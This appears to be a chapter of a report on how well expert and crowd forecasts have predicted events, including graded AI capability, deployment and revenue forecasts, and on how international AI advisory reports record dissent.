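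In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the two sides disagreed sharply about catastrophe but agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. Given how sharply they disagreed, they probably did not agree on this because one side deferred to the other. Both could still be wrong about when such AI will arrive if they relied on the same misleading trend in AI progress.

### Right every year until the last

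A majority can be right almost every time and still be uninformative. Suppose that every January from 2016, organisers ask a panel whether driverless trucks will carry a tenth of American long-haul freight that year, and the trucks first reach that share in 2040. If the majority says "no" every time, it is right in 24 of 25 years, or 96% of the time. Someone who knew nothing about trucks could get the same score by always answering "no".

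The hit rate is the share of forecasts that turn out right. A forecast is informative only to the extent that it differs between cases where the event happens and cases where it doesn't. If the panel says "no" just as firmly in January 2040 as in January 2016, its answer gives readers no reason to revise their estimate of how likely the event is.

To measure this, one can compare the panel with a simple rule that uses only the base rate, which is how often such events happen. A common measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$ (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't):

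$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2 ,\qquad \text{skill}=1-\frac{B}{B_{\text{base}}} .$$

The event happens in one year out of 25, so the simple rule is to forecast 4% every year, which scores 0.0384. A panel that forecasts 0% every year scores 0.04, which is slightly worse. A second panel that forecasts 2% for 22 years and then 10%, 25% and 40% scores about 0.018, for a skill of 54%. Both panels put the chance of wide use below 50% every year, so both have a hit rate of 96%, but only the second gave any warning by raising its forecasts before the event.

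The 4% base rate in this calculation comes from hindsight. In practice, it has to be estimated from other technologies, and people can reasonably disagree about which ones to use.

A high hit rate is even easier to achieve on a narrow question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it may be easy to recognise that the world will get warmer but hard to recognise that it will warm by exactly 2.3 degrees. Similarly, an expert who gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving in each of the 33 years from 2027 to 2059 would say "no" to each year while being 99% sure that AGI will arrive during the period.

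If experts tend to say "not yet", that also changes how much evidence a dissenting vote provides. List shows that the surplus of votes alone no longer determines the strength of the evidence once experts recognise one answer more easily than the other. Suppose that 90% of experts say "no" if a technology won't be in wide use by 2035, but only 55% say "yes" if it will. Experts are then right more often than not in both cases. But a "no" is only twice as likely if the technology won't be in wide use by then as if it will ($0.90/0.45$), while a "yes" is 5.5 times as likely if it will as if it won't ($0.55/0.10$).

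If ten independent experts vote 7 to 3 for "no", the odds in favour of "no" change by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{7}}{5.5^{3}}\approx 0.77 .$$

The 7-to-3 majority for "no" lowers the probability of "no" from 50% to 43%, so it is weak evidence for "yes". A 4-to-0 vote has the same margin but would raise the probability of "no" to 94%. To apply this to AI, an organiser would have to know how often experts say "yes" to technologies that do arrive. Past surveys about technologies whose outcomes are now known could provide an estimate.

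### Which published findings hold up

Replication of published studies is one of the few subjects on which many researchers have made forecasts and soon learned the results. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined data from four projects in which teams repeated experiments from psychology, economics and other social sciences. Before the results came out, other researchers gave the probability that each finding would replicate, which usually meant a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. They then traded contracts on the results in a prediction market, where the final price can serve as a forecast. The data cover 103 findings, with about 72 survey answers for each.

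In the table, the survey counts as right if the average probability was on the correct side of 50%. The last column shows the result of always answering "yes" or always answering "no", whichever turned out better.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Survey right | Best constant answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 40 | 38% | 58% | 63% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
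| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 67% | 54% |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 62% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 66% | 51% |

The last column sets a slightly unfair standard, because nobody knew in advance which constant answer would be better. Even so, the researchers clearly had useful knowledge in only two of the four projects. The markets were correct about 73% of the time overall, but the difference from the survey could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

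The survey's accuracy of 66% is far below what Condorcet's theorem gives for independent judges. If 71 independent people were each right 60% of the time, their majority would be right about 96% of the time. Either individuals were barely better than chance or, more plausibly, they made the same mistakes. The comparison is approximate because Gordon and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead of counting votes. In 33 of the 35 cases where the survey was wrong, the researchers had expected a replication that failed, which points to a shared bias.

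For the same reason, forecasts of failure were much more reliable than forecasts of success. Of the 22 findings that survey respondents collectively expected to fail, 20 did, while 48 of the 81 they expected to replicate did so. Some of the other 33 may have been real effects that the repeat experiment missed. Gordon and colleagues note that this was a particular risk in the two earlier projects.

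Gordon and colleagues don't break their results down by the size of the majority, but two of their findings suggest that larger majorities were more accurate. The correlation between the average probability and the outcome was 0.56, so findings that inspired more confidence replicated more often. When the team replaced each probability with a yes or no and used the share of yes votes as the forecast, the average error fell from 0.42 to 0.39. The second result is weaker than it looks because the team measured error as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards extreme forecasts. If a finding has a 60% chance of replicating, a forecast of 100% has a smaller expected error on this measure than a forecast of 60%. The shares of yes votes also averaged 66%, well above the 49% of findings that replicated, so a reader couldn't have taken them as probabilities. The team has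 published its data, which would allow a direct test of whether larger majorities were more accurate.

A simple rule would have predicted replication as accurately as the market and more accurately than the survey. Findings with strong original statistical evidence (a p-value of 0.005 or less) replicated about 74% of the time, and the others 28%, so predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right about 73% of the time. But the experts' probabilities correlated more strongly with the outcomes than this two-way division did (0.56 against 0.46), so they contained some finer distinctions.

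Later projects had similar results. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports that survey averages were right 72% of the time and final market prices 69%, while a rule based on p-values was right 76%. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, the correlation between average belief and outcome was 0.48 across 26 findings.

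Researchers made worse forecasts when they had no earlier result to work from. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's next-generation social science programme* asked 39 people about 22 new hypotheses and found little evidence that they could predict the results. The small numbers of people and hypotheses may partly explain this. But forecasts of AI deployment in 2040 are more like these than like forecasts of replications, because there has been no earlier trial of the same event.

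### Economic and political forecasters

Economists have had a great deal of practice at forecasting. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has surveyed professional forecasters about the American economy every quarter since 1968. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, analysed 15,455 sets of these forecasts, with 35 forecasters in a typical set. The economists knew something useful, because the mean error of the group's average forecast was 20%, compared with 31% for a standard statistical model that used only past values.

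Averaging many economists' forecasts helped very little, however. A forecaster picked at random was off by about 22%, only two points more than the whole group. If the errors had been independent and centred on the truth, averaging 35 forecasts would have cut the typical error by a factor of about six, to less than 4%. The actual improvement is about what 1.2 independent forecasters would give, since $(22/20)^2$ is 1.21. This estimate is crude, because the percentages mix very different indicators and include some enormous misses. But when one economist misses a recession, the others usually miss it too, and averaging can't remove an error they all make. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, similarly write that combining methods is more valuable when their errors are not highly correlated.

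Agreement among the economists was some indication of how hard the question was. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found that the group's error tended to be larger when its members disagreed more. Forecasts for the current quarter were about three times as accurate as forecasts for a year ahead, and about a quarter as spread out. A narrow spread is therefore a good sign in a field where people regularly find out that they were wrong, but in other fields it could also mean that they all rely on one untested idea.

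Political experts had a much worse record. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on some 82,000 forecasts he had collected over about two decades from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. He often gave them three possible futures, such as no change, more of something or less of it. On average the experts were roughly as accurate as someone who gave each future the same probability, and less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends.

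The experts Tetlock studied were often wrong when they were most confident. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called certain or nearly certain did not. Tetlock chose questions with more than one plausible outcome, so the 15% doesn't apply to everything an expert might call impossible. He also scored experts individually, and a majority who agree that something is impossible may be right more often than one expert who says so.

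Still, the finding is a reason not to take an expert's 0% literally. Some AI researchers gave HLMI a 0% chance of arriving within ten years, and a government should read that as "very unlikely".

### What AI deployment shares with these fields

Quick feedback, many similar cases and a known base rate make it easier for experts to learn and for others to check them. Replication forecasts have all three, since the results arrive within a few years, there are hundreds of cases and about half of the findings hold up. Quarterly economic forecasts have them too.

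Some questions about AI deployment come close. Forecasters will soon learn next year's share of driverless taxi rides. Each new city for a taxi operator or route for a truck company is also a fresh case with many of the same steps, such as mapping, testing, permission and the first paying customer. Organisers could ask a panel to forecast the opening dates of the next 20 routes and learn whether its forecasts are usually too early or too late. They could also measure how strongly the members' errors are correlated and use that figure instead of the assumed 0.2.

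The base rate is harder to establish. An expert who compares driverless trucks with the slow spread of electricity in factories will start from a very different probability than one who compares them with the rapid adoption of ChatGPT. Trucks, like factory equipment, are expensive and slow to replace, which favours the comparison with electricity, but a software update can reach a whole fleet overnight.

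None of the three conditions holds for HLMI or the full automation of labor. Each event can happen only once, the feedback may be decades away, and no earlier technology could do every human task. Until the outcome is known, nobody can measure how accurate individual experts are on such a question or how correlated their errors are, so a reader who sees an 80% majority has to guess both.

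## How past forecasts about AI turned out

Nobody can yet judge the accuracy of forecasts about the full automation of labor, but the outcomes of many narrower forecasts about AI are now known. Most of these are about capability, usually measured by a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. Forecasts of how much people will use AI, or how it will affect their jobs, are scarcer and take longer to resolve.

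### Four AI questions from 2022

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions from the 2022 persuasion tournament had known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The specialists and the superforecasters had both underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the results AI systems went on to achieve:

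| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, one could multiply the ratios, and the results would favour the specialists' view of AI by

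$$2.3\times 3.5\times 2.2\times 3.7\approx 65$$

to 1. But all four depended on whether large language models would improve quickly after 2022. If they amount to a single question, the factor is only about 2.8, the geometric mean of the four ratios. The real weight of the evidence is somewhere between the two, probably nearer the lower figure.

The specialists' advantage also disappears over the full set of 38 questions, which included some on nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough that it could be due to chance. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed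 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and specialists 600,000.

The specialists expected more change than the superforecasters did, both where change was fast and where it was slow. The specialists' better results on AI may therefore reflect knowledge of the field or just a general tendency to expect more from new technology.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which made the "no change" rule hard to beat. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

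### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. Most participants expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists until after 2030 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 model reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median expert thought that this ability would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%.

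Part of the forecasters' error was underestimating what AI could already do. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. A Google model released in February 2024 had already beaten the median virologist. Forecasters who think AI is well behind the experts, when it has already passed most of them, will predict too late a date even if they have a good idea of how fast it is improving.

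A laboratory trial in the same year had the opposite result. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in building a virus. A random half could use the internet and the other half could also use language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the results with the forecasts of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists:

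| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't show that language models made novices worse. It does rule out the typical forecast, since four successes among 77 people would be practically impossible if the true rate were 27%. The virologists were furthest off, perhaps because skills they use every day seem easier to learn than they are. (With only 17 of them, their ranking is uncertain.)

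Within one field, forecasters underestimated AI's performance on a written test and overestimated its usefulness in laboratory work. The laboratory trial came closer to practical use than a written test does, but it didn't measure deployment, because the organisers supplied the materials and the models. One trial can't establish a general rule, and the models have improved since. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected a success rate of 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models.

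### Benchmarks that were supposed to last until 2030

Three of the benchmark questions put to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) already have informative results, although none has reached its formal resolution date.

| Question | Asked in | Median expert | Other views | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | 2025 | 75% | A quarter of experts: 60% or less; 23% of experts: 90% or more | 94% by September 2026 |
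| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2026 | Late 2025 | 14% | Median expert for 2030: 33% | At least 33% shortly after the survey |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | Superforecasters: 3.5 hours; public: 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The best FrontierMath score was 19% when Murphy and colleagues asked the panel to forecast future scores. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports later scores of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. The 23% of experts who expected at least 90% by 2030 were right that scores would get that high, but they may still have expected it years too late. Todd, a panel member who was among those expecting faster progress, forecast 97% by 2030 but only 32% by the end of 2026.

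LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed in December 2025, the level that the median expert had expected for the end of 2030. At least a quarter of superforecasters had forecast 60% or more for that date, so here too a minority expected faster progress. But 33% meant five problems out of 15, so one problem more or fewer would have changed the score by about seven points. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, but that may be for a different set of problems, since the organisers keep changing it.

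METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes four times out of five, was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about it. The median expert expected it to more than double to 3.4 hours in about eight months, but then to take until 2030 to reach eight hours, just over one more doubling. These forecasts imply that progress will slow sharply after 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model closed most of the gap to the end-of-year forecasts within three weeks.

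### A year of forecasts from people who expected AI soon

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most of these forecasters found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so most respondents to the large surveys of AI researchers would be dissenters in this group because they expect HLMI later.

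| Benchmark | Best score when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These medians were much closer to the actual results than the tournament's forecasts or LEAP's, and on SWE-bench Verified the group predicted faster progress than occurred. About a third of the respondents also gave ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the result. On the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of those ranges contained it, which is good calibration for such questions.

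The results still don't show that enthusiasts forecast better than other people. The enthusiasts were forecasting one year ahead, whereas the tournament's members were forecasting two or three years ahead, before ChatGPT came out. Some of the enthusiasts' accuracy was also luck. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, so the two errors partly cancelled. The organisers of OSWorld also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecast and the result are for somewhat different versions of the test.

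The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Many respondents had reasoned that a model was unlikely to invent a new biological threat, but a model could also meet OpenAI's definition by giving beginners meaningful help.

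### Milestones from the surveys of researchers

Katja Grace's team first surveyed AI researchers in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* noted that many of the milestones were forecast to arrive within ten years, a period that has now ended, and would show how reliable the experts were. The respondents had given a 50% chance that AI would write a good high-school essay by 2026, and the same chance that it would do a truck driver's job by 2027. Language models were writing passable school essays by 2023, so the forecast for essays was too late.

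The forecast date for truck driving now looks too early, even as a forecast of when the technology would be feasible. Aurora's trucks drive themselves on a few fixed routes, but for the forecast to be right, a machine that can do a driver's whole job more cheaply than a human would have to appear within about a year.

Zhang and colleagues found that their 2019 respondents expected many AI milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. But by 2023, researchers gave later dates for most of the tasks carried over from the 2016 survey, having come to think that the original majority was too early on them.

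The largest apparent error in the other direction concerns mathematics. According to Todd, the researchers who answered in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and in October it claimed hundreds of other results.

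Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the September solution, and forecasters who failed to foresee it may still score well because of how the question is worded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that LEAP counts a Millennium Prize Problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute does. The Clay institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a solution announced in September 2026 can't count by the end of 2027. Todd calls his own 7% forecast for that date "woefully off", but if he gave it for LEAP's question, it will probably score well.

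### Radiologists and other famous predictions

Famous predictions usually come from one person and include no median or probability. People remember them because they were bold. They are poor evidence about expert majorities, although people often use them that way.

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades this as a miss. The website has no named authors and uses two language models to check its verdicts, so its grades are only a starting point. It cites Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute figures showing that the number of American radiologists rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The institute projects a further rise of 25.7% by 2055 and expects the shortage of radiologists to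 continue.

Those figures show that the advice was wrong, because a student who gave up radiology in 2016 would have missed a profession short of people. They don't settle whether software can read scans better than radiologists, the claim on which Hinton based the advice. If software makes each scan cheaper to read, hospitals may order more scans and need more people to handle the rest of the work. The Ledger's rule counts the prediction as correct only if demand for radiologists or their numbers fell, so it scores a claim about what software can do by what happened to employment.

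Four of the five predictions that the Ledger counts as settled are misses. In the other three misses, Elon Musk predicted an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code. Todd is kinder to the heads of AI companies. He thinks that when they said something would take six months, anyone who allowed six to 18 would have done well. The two judgments are compatible because a prediction with a deadline counts as a complete miss even if the event happens eight months late.

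The one forecast that the Ledger counts as correct is Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's system solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. But a bet shows only that one person thought an event more likely than the other did. Yudkowsky may not have thought this one probable, and he gets the same credit in a count of hits and misses either way.

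Another public disagreement was about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* recounts that the statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Cowen's forecast was much closer. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the institute's July 2026 analysis suggested AI had reached parity with superforecasters. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest.

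### Revenue, working hours and driverless taxis

AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone forecast. Respondents in Epoch AI's analysis expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (roughly the latest month's sales times 12) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Respondents also gave ranges they thought were 80% likely to contain the figure. Only 58% of those ranges did, the worst result in the survey.

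An outdated starting figure explains part of the error. Respondents saw a total of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast about $14 billion from the first figure and $19 billion from the second. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold.

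Forecasts for 2026 were too low as well. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion between them by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

Revenue can rise quickly when a few customers use AI heavily. The share of work hours in which people use generative AI has grown much more slowly. Most LEAP members expected this share to be 4% at the end of 2025, and it was 5.7%, according to Todd. Their forecast was too low, but it overestimated growth. The panel had seen a starting figure of 2.0%, so a forecast of 4% implied that the share would double. The organisers later replaced the starting figure with 4.1%, and the rise from there to 5.7% is about 40%. If growth continued at that pace, the share would reach about 26% in 2030, between the median expert's forecast of 18% and the upper quartile of 30%. The 4.1% is only the midpoint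 of a wide range, so even the 40% is very uncertain.

For driverless taxis, LEAP's first test will be the American share of ride-hailing trips in 2027. The median expert expected that share to rise from 0.27% at the end of 2024 to 7.3%. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and a co-author of LEAP's research, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's interview why he expected only 2.2%. He assumed that the share would double every year, since each new city brings its own regulations and somebody has to build the vehicles. The experts' figure needs the share to triple every year:

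$$0.27\%\times 2^3\approx 2.2\% ,\qquad 0.27\%\times 3^3\approx 7.3\% .$$

Mayland's steady doubling gives 17.3% for 2030, close to the experts' median of 20%. The experts' medians for 2027 and 2030 imply that growth will slow to about 40% a year after 2027. If the share is 2% in 2027, Mayland will have been right about the next few years, but that would not settle the 2030 forecast, because both sides expect nearly the same figure by then.

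LEAP's forecast that AI will use 7% of American electricity also cannot be checked until 2030. Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on overall growth or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. Respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

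### Fast on capability and slow on deployment

The evidence supports about half of a popular summary of this record, which is that people who expect rapid progress are right about what AI can do, while sceptics are right about how quickly the world will use it. Epoch AI's analysis quotes a version of this summary from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Broad panels underestimated how fast AI capabilities would advance, and people who gave early dates came closer, but those who predicted the fastest progress overestimated it. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with events in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they revised to about 75% in July 2026. At 75%, a development that the scenario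 places a year ahead takes 16 months. The estimate also depends on the method, since averaging over single predictions instead of categories had given 75% even before the update. Todd puts the pace at 70% to 90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

Forecasts of AI use may be too slow for software that people can subscribe to immediately and too fast where equipment or institutions have to change first. Revenue grew faster than even *AI 2027* predicted. The largest company had revenue of about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with the forecast of $38 billion. Radiologists and most truck drivers still have their jobs, because replacing them requires hospitals, insurers and regulators to change how they work, and driverless trucks also have to be built. Overestimates for hydrogen and carbon capture fit this pattern, though neither is an AI technology.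 Only a handful of cases support this distinction, and nobody proposed it before seeing them.

The minority who expect fast progress are also not a single group whose record one could check. Mayland's forecast for taxis in 2027 was far below the median expert's, but Mayland gave AI a 40% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, twice the median of about 20%. Todd made high forecasts for benchmarks but expected the economy to carry on much as before. Published results usually give the quartiles for each question separately, so readers can't tell whether the same people gave the highest forecasts on different questions. To test the popular summary, organisers would have to publish each member's forecasts, without names, across capability and deployment questions. That would show whether the same people were right about both.

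### Why forecasts that are too slow fail first

Scoring forecasts before their target dates have passed makes a panel look more prone to predicting events too late than it is. The score counts events that have already happened sooner than forecast but misses those that will happen later than forecast, since a 2030 forecast can't be shown to be too early until 2030 has passed.

Before a forecast's target date, the only error that can show up is that the forecast was too slow. If a panel with no overall bias forecasts 2030 for ten milestones, and five arrive in 2028 and five in 2032, someone who checks in 2029 will find five errors, all of them too slow. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the virology test and the mathematics milestone are all in the record because AI reached them early. The survey for the end of 2025 avoids this problem because all its questions had the same deadline. AI beat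 the median forecast on four of its five benchmarks, two of them narrowly, and fell short on the other. These forecasts still leaned towards underestimating AI, but much less than the four early milestones suggest.

The choice of questions also biases the record. Researchers build benchmarks to be hard for current systems, so scores start with plenty of room to rise. AI companies then work on the tests that attract attention. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic often reports first when it announces a model. Forecasts about such tests are weak evidence of progress on tasks that no company is trying to make its systems better at, and forecasters are rarely asked about those tasks. Websites that collect famous predictions have the opposite bias, because the boldest claims are the most likely to fail.

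Todd offers another reason why forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. He had thought in percentage points, which made a rise from 2% to 4% seem small. But early scores often follow a curve on which that rise is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He also says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was reasonable given what people knew then, even though it turned out badly.

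### Short-range accuracy and views of the distant future

A dissenter who forecasts next year's benchmarks well would deserve extra weight on long-range questions if forecasters like this also tended to be right about the long run. Nobody can observe yet whether they do. Researchers can check whether accurate short-range forecasters agree with one another about the long run, and so far these forecasters disagree.

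The Forecasting Research Institute found that, in the persuasion tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the 38 settled questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. In the survey for 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmarks, and people who expected it later averaged +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. The gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). In the laboratory study, Parry and colleagues found that the 15 most accurate forecasters put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at a median of 0.18%, against 0.3% for the whole group, but opinions within each group differed far more than the two medians did.

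These results can't exclude a moderate link, because a short record measures skill badly. If $\rho$ is the reliability of the accuracy scores (the correlation between two scores for the same people on two similar sets of questions), the correlation that researchers observe shrinks to

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho} .$$

With a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as 0.14. In a group of 169 people, chance produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the tournament could easily have missed a true correlation of that size. More questions with known outcomes would help, provided they didn't all depend on the same year of progress in language models.

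For now, a forecaster's good record on benchmarks justifies giving their predictions extra weight on next year's benchmarks but not on the date of HLMI, whether they expect it earlier or later than the majority does. Seeing results also doesn't quickly bring forecasters' long-range views together. Parry and colleagues told 65 forecasters how the laboratory trial had ended, which surprised most of them. Afterwards, 30 left their estimate of the outbreak risk unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it.

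The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the specialists by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, so several more years without AGI would be very weak evidence of which group understood AI better.

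## How advisory reports and decisions use dissent

Governments have to plan for advanced AI before anyone knows which forecasters were right. Few ministers read surveys or tournament results themselves. Most rely on reports whose writers have decided how much of the experts' disagreement to show.

### Three futures without probabilities

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain started a series of reports on what advanced AI can do and what risks it brings. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A team of more than 30 people wrote early drafts, and outside specialists commented on them. A full draft then went to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers adopted comments "where appropriate". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio,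 who chairs the report, has ultimate responsibility for the text.

The writing group included people with very different expectations. Tom Davidson has modelled how quickly AI could speed up its own development, while Sayash Kapoor co-wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the economy over decades. But according to a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual, including the chair, so readers can't tell which passages Davidson or Kapoor would reject.

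The executive summary describes three plausible paths for AI progress to 2030. Progress could slow or stop, for example because developers run short of data or energy. It could continue at its current rate, or it could accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The summary gives neither a probability for each path nor the number of experts who expect it.

This protects minority views better than a median does, because the reader sees all three paths. But the summary doesn't show whether half the field or only a few people expect a given path, so an official can't tell whether it is likely enough to spend money preparing for. The vote shares that LEAP's experts predicted for its slow and rapid scenarios are some guide, although the scenarios don't match the three paths exactly.

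Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set the rules for the first report in the series, reports had to state where experts agreed, and where and why they didn't. If the panel of national nominees couldn't agree on the content, the chair decided. Panel members who still disagreed, but not the writers, had the right to have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

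Those procedures applied only to the first report, and the government intended to review them before any later one. Bengio and colleagues don't mention dissenting footnotes in their account of how they produced the 2026 report. A report with no dissenting footnotes isn't evidence that everyone agreed unless we know that contributors had the right to add them.

### Forty experts and no rule for dissent

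The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who write an annual report. The resolution covers the choice of members, their conflicts of interest and the election of co-chairs, but it contains no rule for how the panel reaches decisions or records disagreement.

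In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, attributes this vagueness to governments' failure to agree on more detailed principles. A meeting of all member states sets the rules for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whereas the AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own.

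The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested letting an advisory council add dissenting footnotes to the panel's annual report and change its wording by a two-thirds majority. The General Assembly adopted neither idea. When it appointed the panel's members in February 2026, Britain's representative urged them to agree on how they would manage differences of opinion and to publish the procedure, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

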